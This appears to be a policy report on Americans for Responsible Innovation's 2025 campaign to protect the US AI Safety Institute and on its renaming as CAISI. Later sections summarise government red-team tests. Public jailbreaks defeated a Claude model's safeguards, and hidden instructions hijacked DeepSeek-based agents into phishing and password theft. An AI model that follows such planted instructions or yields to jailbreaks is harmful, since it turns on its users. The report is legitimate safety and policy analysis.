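# Americans for Responsible Innovation's 2025 campaign to protect the US AI Safety Institute

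## The institute, its legal position and the group that defended it

The US AI Safety Institute (AISI) was a federal office that tested advanced AI models for dangerous capabilities and wrote voluntary guidance on making them safer. It belonged to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that develops measurements and technical standards. In 2025 the Trump administration cut staff at NIST and, in June, renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). During the first half of that year, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a Washington nonprofit that lobbies on AI policy, tried to keep the institute staffed, funded and testing frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models. ARI campaigned through press statements, joint letters and a policy comment.

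### What the institute was

The Commerce Department announced on 1 November 2023 that it would create the institute through NIST. According to the department's *Department of Commerce to Establish U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute*, it was acting at President Biden's direction. Britain was hosting the first AI Safety Summit that week and set up its own AI Safety Institute at about the same time. Commerce asked the American institute to help develop standards for testing AI models and authenticating AI-generated content, and to provide environments in which researchers could evaluate new risks.

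Three months later, in February 2024, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo appointed Elizabeth Kelly as director and Elham Tabassi as chief technology officer. NIST's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Key Executive Leadership* described the institute's purpose as supporting the duties that Biden's executive order on AI had assigned to the Commerce Department. That description was routine in 2024, but a year later it had become a weakness because the order was no longer in force.

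Brookings' *A technical AI government agency plays a vital role in advancing AI* (2025) lists the institute's work in its first year, including a consortium of more than 280 companies, universities, think tanks and advocacy groups, testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024, and evaluations of a model from each company, published by the end of that year. In November 2024 the United States launched an international network of AI safety institutes at a meeting in San Francisco. In January 2025 NIST published a second draft of guidelines on the misuse of "dual-use" foundation models, meaning general-purpose models with legitimate uses that could also help someone do serious harm.

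None of this work obliged companies to do anything. NIST is not a regulator, and the institute could not license models or delay their release. Brookings compares its role to NIST's work on facial recognition, where since 2017 the agency has evaluated and ranked algorithms that developers choose to submit. Working with AISI was also voluntary. *AI safety advocates slam Trump administration’s reported targeting of standards agency* (Meyer, 2025), published in Fortune, reported that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Apple and Meta signed up to help with its guidelines and standards, while Elon Musk's xAI and Tesla did not. The one compulsory element in the Biden administration's approach was a requirement under the Defense Production Act that developers share test results with the government. It came from the executive order, and the institute had no such power of its own.

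The institute's exact size is unclear. NIST as a whole had about 3,400 employees and an annual budget of just over $1.6 billion when Kelly took over, according to VentureBeat's *Biden appoints AI Safety Institute leaders as NIST funding concerns linger*. In January 2024, a bipartisan group of senators had asked the Senate Appropriations Committee for $10 million to help establish the institute, or about 0.6% of NIST's budget. This request gives a rough idea of the institute's scale at the start of 2025, but not its actual budget. News coverage in February 2025 reported that most of the staff were still on probation, but gave no headcount.

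### Why it was exposed

Congress had never passed a law establishing the institute, so a new administration could reshape or close it without asking Congress. In March 2025, Brookings described it as existing "on a temporary basis" within NIST and urged Congress to authorize it permanently. The new Commerce secretary renamed it that June, also without asking Congress, in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025).

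In January 2025 President Trump revoked Biden's AI order. As Meyer pointed out, this did not close the institute, because the Commerce Department had created it. But it did remove the stated reason for having the institute. Trump also ordered a review, within 180 days, of every policy and action that agencies had taken under the old order, to suspend, revise or rescind any that stood in the way of American dominance in AI. If NIST's own account of the institute's purpose is right, the review covered the institute. Brookings was optimistic, arguing that the review gave the administration a chance to keep the parts of the old policy that worked, including the institute.

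The staff were vulnerable because the institute was new. Federal workers are on probation for a period after they start a job, typically a year, and an agency can dismiss them more easily during that time. Kelly had taken charge in February 2024, so anyone she hired after that would still have been on a one-year probation in early February 2025. A government-wide cut aimed at probationary workers was therefore bound to fall heavily on the institute, regardless of its work. Axios made the same point at the time and left open whether the administration was targeting the institute for its focus on safety or because its staff were the easiest to fire.

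ARI and its allies asked Congress for both an authorization, a law that establishes an office and sets its duties, and an appropriation, a law that provides money for a given year. In February 2025, Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, promised to reintroduce an authorization bill that would give the institute statutory authority. On its own, such a law can leave an office with duties but no money. Tech Policy Press' *January 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) describes a spending package that would appropriate up to $10 million for CAISI but leave open whether the office had to exist the following year. The department could spend less than $10 million on CAISI, whereas the package would set a minimum of $55 million for NIST's existing AI measurement programs.

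Even a law and funding from Congress would not have made the institute safe. CHIPS for America, the semiconductor program also housed at NIST, carried out a law that Congress had passed and funded, yet Axios reported that the planned cuts would hit more than half of its staff. A statute protects an office from abolition by the executive branch alone, but it gives much less protection to recent hires on probation.

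### January and February 2025

Kelly, the institute's director, announced on LinkedIn that she was leaving, and her departure took effect on 5 February. Insurance Journal's *AI Safety Institute Director Leaves Role* (2025) said her exit left the direction of the young office open under Trump. NIST's director, Laurie Locascio, had stepped down at the start of the year to run the American National Standards Institute, a private standards body. So neither the institute nor its parent agency had a permanent head when reports of large cuts appeared two weeks later.

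The AI Action Summit in Paris, the latest in a series of international meetings that Britain had begun in 2023, took place between Kelly's exit and those reports. Vice President JD Vance told the summit that the future of AI would not be "won by hand-wringing about safety", and the United States declined to sign the closing declaration. Axios reported in February that AISI employees had not been invited. Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025) repeated in May that the institute had been absent. Both accounts come from one outlet, and the February article does not identify who made the decision, so the absence is weaker evidence of the administration's intentions than Vance's speech. Still, the United States had launched a network of such institutes in November, and three months later it sent a delegation to the main international meeting on AI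 without staff from its own institute.

Days after the summit, the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said the institute would no longer work on social issues such as bias and disinformation.

Some signals from Washington were good for AISI, however. At his confirmation hearing, Howard Lutnick, Trump's choice for Commerce secretary, had praised NIST's scientists and their understanding of AI, and had said he wanted a "light-touch model" of AI standards like the one the government used in cybersecurity. That was close to the institute's purpose. No statute bound him, so much depended on whether he meant what he said.

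On 19 February Axios and Bloomberg reported that the administration was about to dismiss as many as 500 NIST employees. Within a day, ARI responded with *ARI Opposes Firing of NIST Staff*, in which MacKenzie objected to the dismissals and noted that ARI, along with companies, nonprofits and universities, had already called for a law authorizing the institute.

### Americans for Responsible Innovation

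Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, and Eric Gastfriend, a technology entrepreneur, founded ARI in late 2023, at about the time Commerce announced the institute, and launched it publicly on 6 March 2024. Carson is its president and Gastfriend its executive director. ARI is a 501(c)(4), a type of nonprofit that can lobby much more freely than an ordinary charity. Its sister charity, the Center for Responsible Innovation, is a 501(c)(3).

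Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) says its mission is to help policymakers build a framework for new technologies that protects the public while encouraging innovation. Its launch statement, *Announcing Americans for Responsible Innovation* (Carson and Gastfriend, 2024), divided the work into current harms such as algorithmic bias and election interference, national security issues such as export controls, and emerging risks that might grow as AI improves. ARI's *Steering AI Policy in the Right Direction* adds ten principles, including "upskilling government" and "maintaining America's lead". An office of technical experts inside NIST fits both of these principles rather well. ARI stressed the second in February 2025, when Carson called the cuts "a gift to China".

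ARI says that it takes no money from for-profit corporations or from outside the United States, and that its donors have no say in how it operates. At the launch, its founders said that individuals, rather than industry, paid for the work. Its donors now also include the organizations Inclusive Abundance Action, Omidyar Network and Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy). Open Philanthropy's *Americans for Responsible Innovation General Support* records a grant of $3 million over two years, made under its program on potential risks from advanced AI. If ARI keeps to its rule, it was not speaking for the AI companies that might gain from a friendly testing office. But it was not disinterested, because at least one large donor supported it out of concern about AI risk, and people with that concern had reason to want the institute to survive.

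Before 2025, ARI had already lobbied on spending bills that covered NIST, the institute's parent agency. In its official report for the third quarter of 2024, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2024) declared $230,000 in lobbying expenses. The report lists AI governance in general and, separately, AI in the fiscal 2025 appropriations bills for the Commerce Department, which includes NIST. Its two named lobbyists, Douglass Calidas, a former chief of staff to Senator Amy Klobuchar, and Satya Thallam, a former senior counselor at the White House budget office, contacted both the House and the Senate.

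The available figure for 2025 is rougher. Legis1, a commercial site that tracks lobbying, puts ARI's spending since April 2024 at $2.81 million, in an undated article that mentions events as late as March 2026. If ARI spent evenly over that period, its 2025 total would be about $1.5 million. Most of that may have had little to do with AISI. Legis1 lists the group's earlier lobbying subjects as the TAKE IT DOWN Act (a law against sexual deepfakes), H.R. 1 (the 2025 budget bill) and appropriations related to AI. Only the last directly concerns the institute's funding.

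### The documents

This report uses "campaign" loosely for what ARI did on the institute's behalf. ARI's February and June statements mention no named campaign. *Advocacy with an Impact*, ARI's page on its 2025 successes, highlights the TAKE IT DOWN Act and the defeat of a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws, but does not mention AISI. It describes the effort against the ban as a campaign that ARI led, with more than 25,000 signatures and a letter from 260 state lawmakers. A page of success stories would naturally leave out unfinished work, so the omission proves little about how hard ARI worked for the institute, but it does suggest that this was one part of the group's work and not its main focus.

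The documents run from the February statement to MacKenzie's response to the renaming, issued in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* after Lutnick's announcement of 3 June. In between, ARI turned to the officials and legislators who could act. The administration controlled the institute's staff and whether it continued to exist, and only Congress could provide a statute or money.

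| Date (2025) | Type | Addressee |
|---|---|---|
| About 20 February | Press statement | Press and public |
| 6 March | Letter | Federal policymakers |
| 10 March | Letter | Federal policymakers |
| 14 March | Policy comment | Federal government |
| Spring | Appropriations letters | Congressional appropriators |
| Early June | Press statement | Press and public |

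## Warnings about staff cuts, and the dismissals that followed

On 19 February 2025, Axios' *Scoop* reported that NIST was preparing to dismiss 497 people, roughly one in seven of its staff. They included 74 postdoctoral researchers, 57% of the CHIPS employees working on manufacturing incentives and 67% of those in research and development. Axios wrote that the cuts would gut AISI, but none of that day's reports gave a figure for the institute.

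Bloomberg Government's *Trump Team Plans Mass Firings at Key Agency for AI and Chips* (2025) was more cautious. Some employees had already received verbal notice, but some of Bloomberg's sources said the scope of the cuts was still undecided. Bloomberg put the total at "as many as roughly 500" and wrote that AISI's staff "could also face cuts". Axios had reported that all of NIST's probationary employees were expecting dismissal, so 497 may have been the number of people on probation, and therefore an upper limit rather than a settled plan.

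### ARI's forecast and its argument about China

In its statement, ARI assumed the larger cut, in which NIST would fire all its probationary employees. MacKenzie wrote that headcount would then probably fall by more than 50% in offices "key to AI innovation", including AISI and CHIPS for America. The estimate for CHIPS matched the percentages that Axios had published. ARI gave no count for AISI and noted only that many of its staff had arrived within the past year, but the inference was reasonable. In Hyperdimensional's *On the US AI Safety Institute*, the policy writer Dean Ball wrote that virtually all of AISI's staff were probationary, so "more than 50%" was, if anything, too low for such a cut.

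Carson argued that NIST maintains American leadership in AI, that competition from China is growing, and that cutting NIST therefore helps China. He did not explain how cutting model testers would help Chinese developers. The link is clearest for semiconductors, where the staff at risk were distributing funds for American factories. Three House Democrats made that case in a 25 February letter to Lutnick, which Broadband Breakfast's *DOGE Hits NIST, Sparks Industry Concerns* (2025) quotes. For AISI, the argument also requires that government testing and standards make American AI more competitive, a claim ARI made in March.

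The Center for AI Policy, another Washington advocacy group, defended the institute on different grounds. Its executive director, Jason Green-Lowe, argued in *CAIP Responds to Reported Mass Layoffs at NIST's AI Safety Institute* (2025) that the dismissals would deprive the government of the "eyes and ears" it needed to spot nuclear and biological risks from AI, while saving a trivial amount of money.

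Green-Lowe's request was narrower than ARI's objection. He set aside the merits of cutting probationary staff in other departments and asked senior officials to make exceptions for NIST's AI experts. He appealed to Elon Musk, who was leading the administration's cost-cutting Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), by citing Musk's own bid to return OpenAI to a focus on safety. He also wanted Lutnick to explain publicly how he would protect the institute's work from broad budget cuts.

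Green-Lowe's argument fits AISI's testing work better than Carson's, but Carson's is closer to the administration's stated priorities, which Vance had just made clear in his Paris speech. At least some people on the right would still listen to an argument about catastrophe. Ball criticized Biden-era AI safety policy because he thought it had mixed up catastrophic risks with bias and misinformation, but he argued that measuring catastrophic risks was obviously a job for government and that rebuilding the capacity elsewhere would be more trouble than keeping AISI.

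### The administration's reasons

The public explanation for the cuts did not single out AISI. Broadband Breakfast links them to an executive order of 11 February against "waste, bloat, and insularity" in government. NIST and the Commerce Department had not answered requests for comment when Meyer published his article, and NIST did not immediately respond to Bloomberg.

The government argued in court that agencies had dismissed probationary workers for poor performance. FedScoop's *Agencies that fired 25,000 federal workers comply with court-ordered reinstatements* (2025) describes how Judge James Bredar of the federal district court in Maryland rejected this argument on 13 March. He found that the dismissals were mass layoffs, formally called reductions in force, which require advance notice.

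Policy may also have played a part. Bloomberg reported the planned layoffs alongside the administration's shift from managing AI's risks to promoting innovation, and Lutnick had told senators he would review the department's AI initiatives and chips programs. The evidence of hostility is stronger for chips than for AI safety, because within days of the dismissals Trump vowed to dismantle the CHIPS Act.

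### 73 dismissals

NIST had planned to fire probationary staff on Friday, 28 February. According to Government Executive's *Some agencies are still firing probationers while others have recalled theirs* (2025), it held off because of a court ruling that week. Judge William Alsup, in California, had found that the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's central personnel agency, had no authority to order other agencies to fire their employees. His ruling covered only a handful of agencies, not including NIST. NIST dismissed 73 people on Monday, 3 March.

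The 73 dismissals were about 15% of the reported 497 and 2% of NIST's workforce. Axios reported that 42 of the 73 worked in the CHIPS offices and that the cuts included no technical staff. Nextgov's *NIST fires over 70 probationary employees* gives the same two totals but describes the 42 as people hired under provisions of the CHIPS Act, who may not be quite the same group. Nextgov also quotes a dismissed employee who said CHIPS for America lost two-thirds of its staff. If 42 people were two-thirds of the program, it had only about 63 employees, so either the fraction is wrong or the two figures cover different groups.

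ARI's forecast for AISI did not come true in March. The reports do not break down the other 31 dismissals at NIST by office. AISI could have lost administrators, but the cut spared technical staff, so a technical office cannot have lost half its people. Ball also wrote that the threat to the institute "did not come to fruition". The Foundation for American Innovation's repost, *On the US AI Safety Institute* (2025), dates his essay to 6 March, three days after the dismissals.

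The forecast was wrong because it was based on NIST firing every employee on probation, which did not happen. ARI understandably took the reports seriously, though Bloomberg had already written that the scope of the cuts was undecided.

All these counts come from unnamed sources. Axios, Government Executive and Nextgov agree on 73, but they may have spoken to the same people. Only Axios reported that no technical staff lost their jobs, the claim that matters most for AISI. Ball's essay supports that claim but gives no source.

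### Why the cut was smaller

The protests may not explain the gap between 497 and 73. Of ARI's statement and its two March letters, only the statement came before 3 March, and the gap has several other explanations.

Alsup's ruling clearly delayed the dismissals, but it did not bind NIST, so it does not by itself explain why the agency then chose 73 people. The ruling may have had a larger effect indirectly, through OPM's revised guidance, which made clear that OPM was not requiring agencies to fire probationary workers. That would have left NIST freer to decide whom it needed. The dismissals fit that account. Axios reported that some CHIPS employees kept their jobs because the program was still paying companies, and an agency protecting its core work would also want to keep its technical staff.

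Other people were pressing the administration at the same time. AIP's *The Week of Feb 24, 2025* (2025) mentions reports that some congressional Republicans were privately objecting to the scale of the layoffs across government. Agencies that ARI's statement did not mention also escaped cuts or reversed them. NASA had received a last-minute reprieve, and the National Science Foundation decided after the court ruling to rehire the probationary employees it had fired. ARI may still have had some influence, perhaps by helping to draw officials' attention to AISI, but establishing whether it did would take something like an official's account of how NIST drew up the final list.

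### Two letters to Lutnick

ARI had some goodwill with Lutnick, the new Commerce secretary. In early February it had joined the Center for AI Policy, Encode, the Future of Life Institute and the Institute for Progress in urging senators to confirm him. Their letter, which Axios obtained, praised his "strong commitment to responsible AI policy" and cited his support for standard setting at NIST and for export controls. The endorsement put Lutnick's promising remarks about NIST on the record, but ARI gave it before he had made any decisions. The Senate confirmed him on 18 February, and NIST dismissed the 73 employees less than two weeks later.

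ARI's next two letters to him came too late to help those employees, but more cuts were possible. Broadband Breakfast reported that agencies had until 13 March to submit plans for drastic staff reductions.

On 6 March, the AI Innovators Alliance (2025) wrote to Lutnick and to David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency. Gastfriend signed the letter first, followed by 20 startup founders, executives and investors. They asked the two men to champion US-led standards for evaluating AI, support the National AI Research Resource (a pilot program that gives researchers access to computing power and data), and attract and keep technical talent in government. They argued that the government needs better measurement science to understand what frontier models can do, and that this was AISI's role. They also supplied a step missing from Carson's February argument, warning that if the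 United States did not set standards, the EU or China would, and foreign companies would gain an edge.

The founders mentioned AISI by name, which made it harder for an official to agree with them about standards and still close the institute. It also helped that they represented small technology companies, which an administration suspicious of safety advocates might listen to. In *AI Innovators Alliance Calls on Trump to Support AISI, NIST*, MacKenzie quotes Gastfriend placing AISI "squarely on the pro-innovation side".

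The founders gave up urgency in their letter. They congratulated Lutnick and Sacks on their appointments and did not mention that NIST had fired 73 people three days earlier. They also did not explicitly ask for AISI to survive, and the headline of ARI's press release is more direct on that point than anything in the letter. Using the institute's name also carried a risk, because the administration disliked the word "safety".

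i2Coalition's *Advancing American AI Leadership* (2025) is the letter that eight organizations sent Lutnick on 10 March, and it never names AISI. ARI and the Center for AI Policy signed it with six industry and technology policy groups, including TechNet and the Software & Information Industry Association. They traced NIST's AI work to Trump's first term, when an executive order had told the agency to plan for technical standards. They cautioned that "downsizing NIST or eliminating these initiatives" would hurt the American AI industry. But they also accepted "the need to shift priorities toward a security-focused approach" and offered to help with a "reshaped" one.

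This wording made a broad coalition possible. A trade association could defend voluntary standards without taking a position on catastrophic risk, and Lutnick could agree without defending anything associated with Biden. The press treated the result as a warning from industry. FedScoop's *NIST cuts would put US behind AI eightball* (2025) calls the signatories "leading tech associations", a description that hardly fits ARI. The coalition also objected to staff cuts more directly than the startup founders had.

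The drawback was that Lutnick could have granted everything in the letter and still closed AISI, so long as NIST kept its standards work. This was a considerable concession for the Center for AI Policy, because three weeks earlier Green-Lowe had called the institute "the only office protecting us against catastrophe". The groups may have judged that a new focus was coming anyway and that the staff mattered more than the institute's name. Jim Secreto, a former Commerce official under Raimondo, had similarly suggested in Axios' *How AI safety is dying in government* (2025) that the administration should keep the technical staff even if it wanted a different policy. ARI gave similar advice in its policy comment of 14 March.

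One letter ties AISI to standards, and the other opposes cuts to its parent agency. The two work better together, but neither contains an explicit request to keep AISI and its staff.

### Departures through the rest of 2025

Bredar's order of 13 March covered the Commerce Department, which told its fired probationary workers four days later that it was reinstating them on administrative leave, according to Bloomberg Law's *Commerce Moves to Reinstate Terminated Employees Per Court Order* (2025). On 9 April an appeals court allowed the firings to resume, as Michigan Public's *Appeals court clears the way for Trump to fire probationary federal workers* (2025) reported. Douglas and Volcovici reported for Reuters that Commerce then restored the original dismissals at the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, another of its agencies. It probably did the same at NIST, but their report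 does not cover the 73 employees dismissed there.

*Federal Science Workforce Declines Sharply Under Trump* (Zhang, 2026) used OPM data to show that NIST shrank by 17% in 2025 and that more than 700 people left. The 73 dismissals would account for only about a tenth of those departures. About 80 people took the administration's deferred resignation offer, which paid them for several months after they agreed to quit. The data show no completed reductions in force at NIST. A hiring freeze that began in January made it harder to replace people who left.

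Those losses included technical staff. In CyberScoop's *NIST officials detail impact of staff cuts on encryption and other priorities* (2026), Kevin Stine, director of NIST's Information Technology Laboratory, said that his laboratory had lost about 89 employees in a year, nearly a quarter of its staff, leaving 289. ARI had warned in February about mass firing, but NIST as a whole lost many more employees gradually.

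Neither Zhang nor CyberScoop gives a figure for AISI, so its share of NIST's staff losses is unclear. If AISI shrank at the same rate as NIST, it lost about one person in six, well below the half that ARI feared. But its staff had skills that AI companies wanted, so they may have left at a higher rate.

The best-documented departure is still Kelly's in February. She gave no hint of protest, writing that AISI's "future is bright", Insurance Journal reported. ExecutiveGov's *NIST's CAISI Seeks Partners to Advance AI Action Plan Priorities* reported that by 19 December the renamed institute was looking for AI experts to hire or bring in as guest researchers, because it had 17 assignments under the administration's AI plan. Without a headcount, it is hard to know how many of those recruits would replace people who had left.

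## The case for testing models, and the institute's work after its renaming

ARI wanted AISI to keep its technical staff because of the work they did. The most unusual part of that work was testing models before companies released them, which AISI could do only if the companies agreed.

### The 2024 agreements

In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic each signed a memorandum of understanding under which AISI would receive their major new models before and after public release, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. The companies and AISI would also do joint research on how to evaluate models and reduce their risks. AISI planned to work with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements to both companies.

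AISI still could not stop a company from releasing a model. *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) described the memoranda as not legally binding, so a company could presumably withhold a model from testing or ignore the institute's advice without penalty. NIST had also tied both the agreements and the institute to Biden's executive order.

### What one test found

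AISI and the UK institute tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in autumn 2024. They had access for a limited period and gave Anthropic their findings before it released the model on 22 October. NIST published *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* on 19 November.

The institutes ran separate tests of the model's abilities in biology, hacking, and software and AI development, and of the safeguards meant to stop it from answering harmful requests. Some tests were sets of questions, which another model usually graded. In others, the model worked as an agent, using software tools to complete a task step by step. The testers also ran the previous Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1-preview and GPT-4o to see how much the new model added to what people could already use, which is easier to measure than how dangerous it was in absolute terms.

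The new model was little better at hacking than older ones. It solved 13 of AISI's 40 publicly available challenges (32.5%), while the best older model solved 14 (35%). NIST warned that small differences might fall within the margin of error. The British testers found a somewhat larger gap in the new model's favor, with it solving 36% of apprentice-level tasks compared with 29%. The new model also did better at AI development. It averaged 57% on a scale where 100% is the most that humans had managed to improve a set of machine learning models, and the best older model averaged 48%.

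The biology results were more worrying. On its own, the model did no better than the older models on multiple-choice questions about research tasks and usually scored well below human experts. But when AISI gave it access to bioinformatics software, its scores rose, at times above the experts'. Testing the model alone would therefore have underestimated what someone could do with it and some specialist tools.

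AISI tested the safeguards with publicly available jailbreaks, which are inputs designed to make a model answer requests it should refuse, and the jailbreaks worked in most cases. The British testers got the same result with a mix of public and private jailbreaks. Anthropic knew this before it released the model, but NIST did not say in its summary whether the company changed anything as a result. NIST noted that other models had the same weakness and that companies have other ways of preventing misuse. It called all the findings preliminary because the testers had limited time and resources.

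In December, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) published a second joint test, of OpenAI's o1. The two tests were the best public evidence of what the government would lose by closing AISI.

### ARI's comment on the AI Action Plan

ARI had a chance to use that evidence in March 2025, when the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy was collecting public comments for its AI Action Plan. On 14 March, ARI submitted 26 recommendations, grouped under the administration's goals of national security, human flourishing and economic competitiveness (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2025).

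The first recommendation was to "empower" AISI to protect national security. ARI argued that the most plausible catastrophic risks from AI over the next four years were in biology and cybersecurity, and that AISI had the technical ability to keep the White House informed as those risks changed. It also wanted AISI to evaluate foreign models such as DeepSeek R1, the Chinese model that had drawn wide attention that January, to find out how far ahead the United States was. The findings would go to the National Security Council and the Office of Science and Technology Policy.

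In Recommendation 20, ARI made an economic case for AISI. It argued that businesses will not fully adopt AI until it reliably avoids major errors, and that China had set up its own counterpart to AISI, with top researchers, to work on the problem. ARI therefore wanted the government to fund AISI well enough to attract the best technical staff and lead research on reliability. This work differs from testing whether a model could help someone make a pathogen, and ARI did not say how AISI should divide its time. Although the recommendation was titled "Strengthen and focus AISI", ARI proposed more tasks for AISI elsewhere in the comment, including helping the Justice Department address scams against the elderly and advising the health department on its list of dangerous biological agents.

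In its last recommendation, number 26, ARI warned that the government would struggle to rehire AI experts it had laid off, and asked agencies planning cuts to minimize the effect on their "AI competence". The recommendation did not name AISI or mention the dismissals at NIST 11 days earlier. It also did not oppose workforce cuts in general, which made the request easier for the administration to grant.

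ARI did not mention the agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in its comment, nor did Carson in his June statement on the renaming. The agreements matter to the argument because money and staff alone would not have given AISI access to unreleased American models. Anyone can download and test DeepSeek's models, but AISI could see the next OpenAI or Anthropic model early only if the company cooperated. ARI may have left the agreements out because of their connection to Biden's order. As a result, it defended AISI mostly as a source of information for the government and said little about how testing could make a model safer before its release.

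AISI was also only one of ARI's concerns in the comment. In the press release, *ARI Urges Administration to Pursue Proactive AI Agenda*, MacKenzie quoted Gastfriend warning that a hands-off approach would repeat the mistakes of social media policy, but did not name the institute.

### The renaming

On 3 June 2025, Lutnick announced that AISI would become CAISI. He complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security", although AISI had never regulated anyone, and promised that innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards".

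The U.S. Department of Commerce gave CAISI more familiar tasks. CAISI would work within NIST to make voluntary agreements with AI developers, evaluate models for national security risks and help write voluntary guidelines. The department told it to focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". AISI had already tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet for biological and hacking abilities, so much of its testing work could continue.

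The department dropped the word "safety" from the institute's name and from its list of tasks, which referred to security instead. The emphasis on demonstrable risks could also exclude more speculative ones, such as a model escaping human control, though the department did not rule out work on them. Several of the new tasks concerned foreign competition. CAISI would compare American and "adversary" systems, track how widely people were adopting foreign AI, and look for backdoors and foreign influence in it. It would also represent the United States abroad in opposing "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by other governments. This last task is closer to trade diplomacy than to measurement, and fits poorly with the international network of safety institutes that the United States had launched seven months earlier.

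Carson welcomed the change in ARI's statement, which MacKenzie wrote. Carson said the "continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name" reflected support from both parties, industry and the public. He took CAISI's focus on evaluating models and finding security flaws as a sign the administration understood that innovation and security "must go hand in hand". He added that lawmakers now had to give CAISI "sufficient resources and authority". He did not respond to Lutnick's remarks about censorship. ARI had good reasons to be generous, since it still needed Lutnick's goodwill and could present the outcome as a success.

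ARI also gave the administration more credit than it had earned. MacKenzie wrote that NIST's work evaluating frontier AI had begun in Trump's first term, but NIST had called the 2024 testing agreements the first of their kind. The March coalition letter had made the more defensible claim that only NIST's AI standards work went back to that term.

In *Renaming the US AI Safety Institute Is About Priorities, Not Semantics*, Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka (2025) thought the government was giving up long-term risk reduction and public accountability in favor of speed and global competitiveness. They argued that security work is well documented and measurable but can be narrow, whereas "safety" implies a wider commitment to preventing harm. They also noted that Commerce had made CAISI industry's "primary point of contact", which resembled OpenAI's March proposal to turn AISI into a single "front door"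 to the government for AI companies.

Their other evidence was an analysis of the 10,068 public comments on the Action Plan. Close to 94% of the civil society respondents emphasized public interest, responsible AI and safety, while 41% of the submissions from big technology companies favored acceleration. Carvão and colleagues concluded that the administration was ignoring the public. But people who answer a government request for comments are not a representative sample, so the figures are better evidence of what organized groups think than of public opinion.

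Carson and his critics were partly addressing different questions. Carson cared most about whether the testing would continue, while Carvão and colleagues asked what it would be for and who would see the results. In July 2025 both sides had little evidence beyond a press release, because CAISI had hardly begun work under its new name.

### CAISI's first year

The first good evidence came in September 2025, and it supported Carson. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) described CAISI's work with both companies and the renamed UK AI Security Institute to find security flaws in the companies' systems. OpenAI and Anthropic published accounts of specific improvements they had made as a result. Although the companies were describing their own conduct, their accounts are better evidence that testing changed something than NIST's summary of the Claude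 test. NIST also wrote that CAISI had been helping American developers "for the last year", which includes months when it was still called AISI.

Five days later, CAISI published an evaluation of three models from DeepSeek, including the R1 model that ARI had named in March. CAISI compared them with four American models on 19 benchmarks, including private ones it had helped build. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reported that the best American model won on almost every benchmark, and that the gaps were biggest in software engineering and hacking.

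CAISI also tested whether hidden malicious instructions could divert an AI agent from its user's task, an attack called agent hijacking. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely to follow such instructions as agents built on leading American models. In the simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails and stole passwords. When testers used a common jailbreaking technique, the same DeepSeek model answered 94% of plainly malicious requests, while the American models answered 8%.

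This was the kind of evaluation ARI had requested, but it also gave some support to Carvão and colleagues' argument. CAISI measured how often the models repeated misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives, which has little to do with weapons or hacking. Lutnick used the results to announce that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". An office may find it hard to publish unfavorable results about American products when its secretary wants to promote them.

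However, CAISI did publish some awkward results. In its 2025 evaluation, one American model cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's best model for similar performance. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026), published on 1 May, listed among its key findings that DeepSeek's newer model was cheaper than the closest American equivalent, GPT-5.4 mini, on five of seven benchmarks.

The 2026 evaluation also answered ARI's question about the size of the American lead, which CAISI put at about eight months. To get this figure, it treated models as students and benchmark tasks as exam questions. Each model *i* has an ability θᵢ and each task *j* a difficulty δⱼ, and the probability of success is

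p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ)).

A model has an even chance of solving a task whose difficulty matches its ability. CAISI estimated the models' abilities and the tasks' difficulties from 35 models' results on 16 benchmarks, then converted the abilities to a scale where every 200 points triples the odds of solving a given task. DeepSeek V4 scored about 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 about 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task are roughly 12 times DeepSeek V4's.

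By DeepSeek's own figures, V4 matched American models that were only two months old. CAISI found that V4 did worse on tests DeepSeek had not reported, including some that were not public. CAISI had committed to its benchmarks in advance, so it could not pick the ones that made DeepSeek look bad. This independent government measurement was useful, whatever one thinks of its competitive purpose.

### The 2026 agreements

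On 5 May 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Musk's xAI had stayed out of AISI's earlier standards work. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* said the new agreements, like those of 2024, covered testing before and after release. By then, CAISI had completed more than 40 such evaluations, some on models still unreleased.

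CAISI had also renegotiated its earlier partnerships to reflect Lutnick's instructions and the AI Action Plan. Testing could now take place in classified settings, with evaluators from other agencies taking part. Developers often supplied versions of their models with safeguards reduced or removed, so that testers could see what the models could do without them.

Carson was right about the amount of testing, since CAISI worked with more companies and did far more evaluations than AISI had in 2024. But NIST did not name the models included in the figure of 40 or say what CAISI had found, and any improvements by companies remained voluntary. Carvão and colleagues had worried about accountability, and outsiders could learn less from this announcement than from the single test of Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

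### Testing behind closed doors

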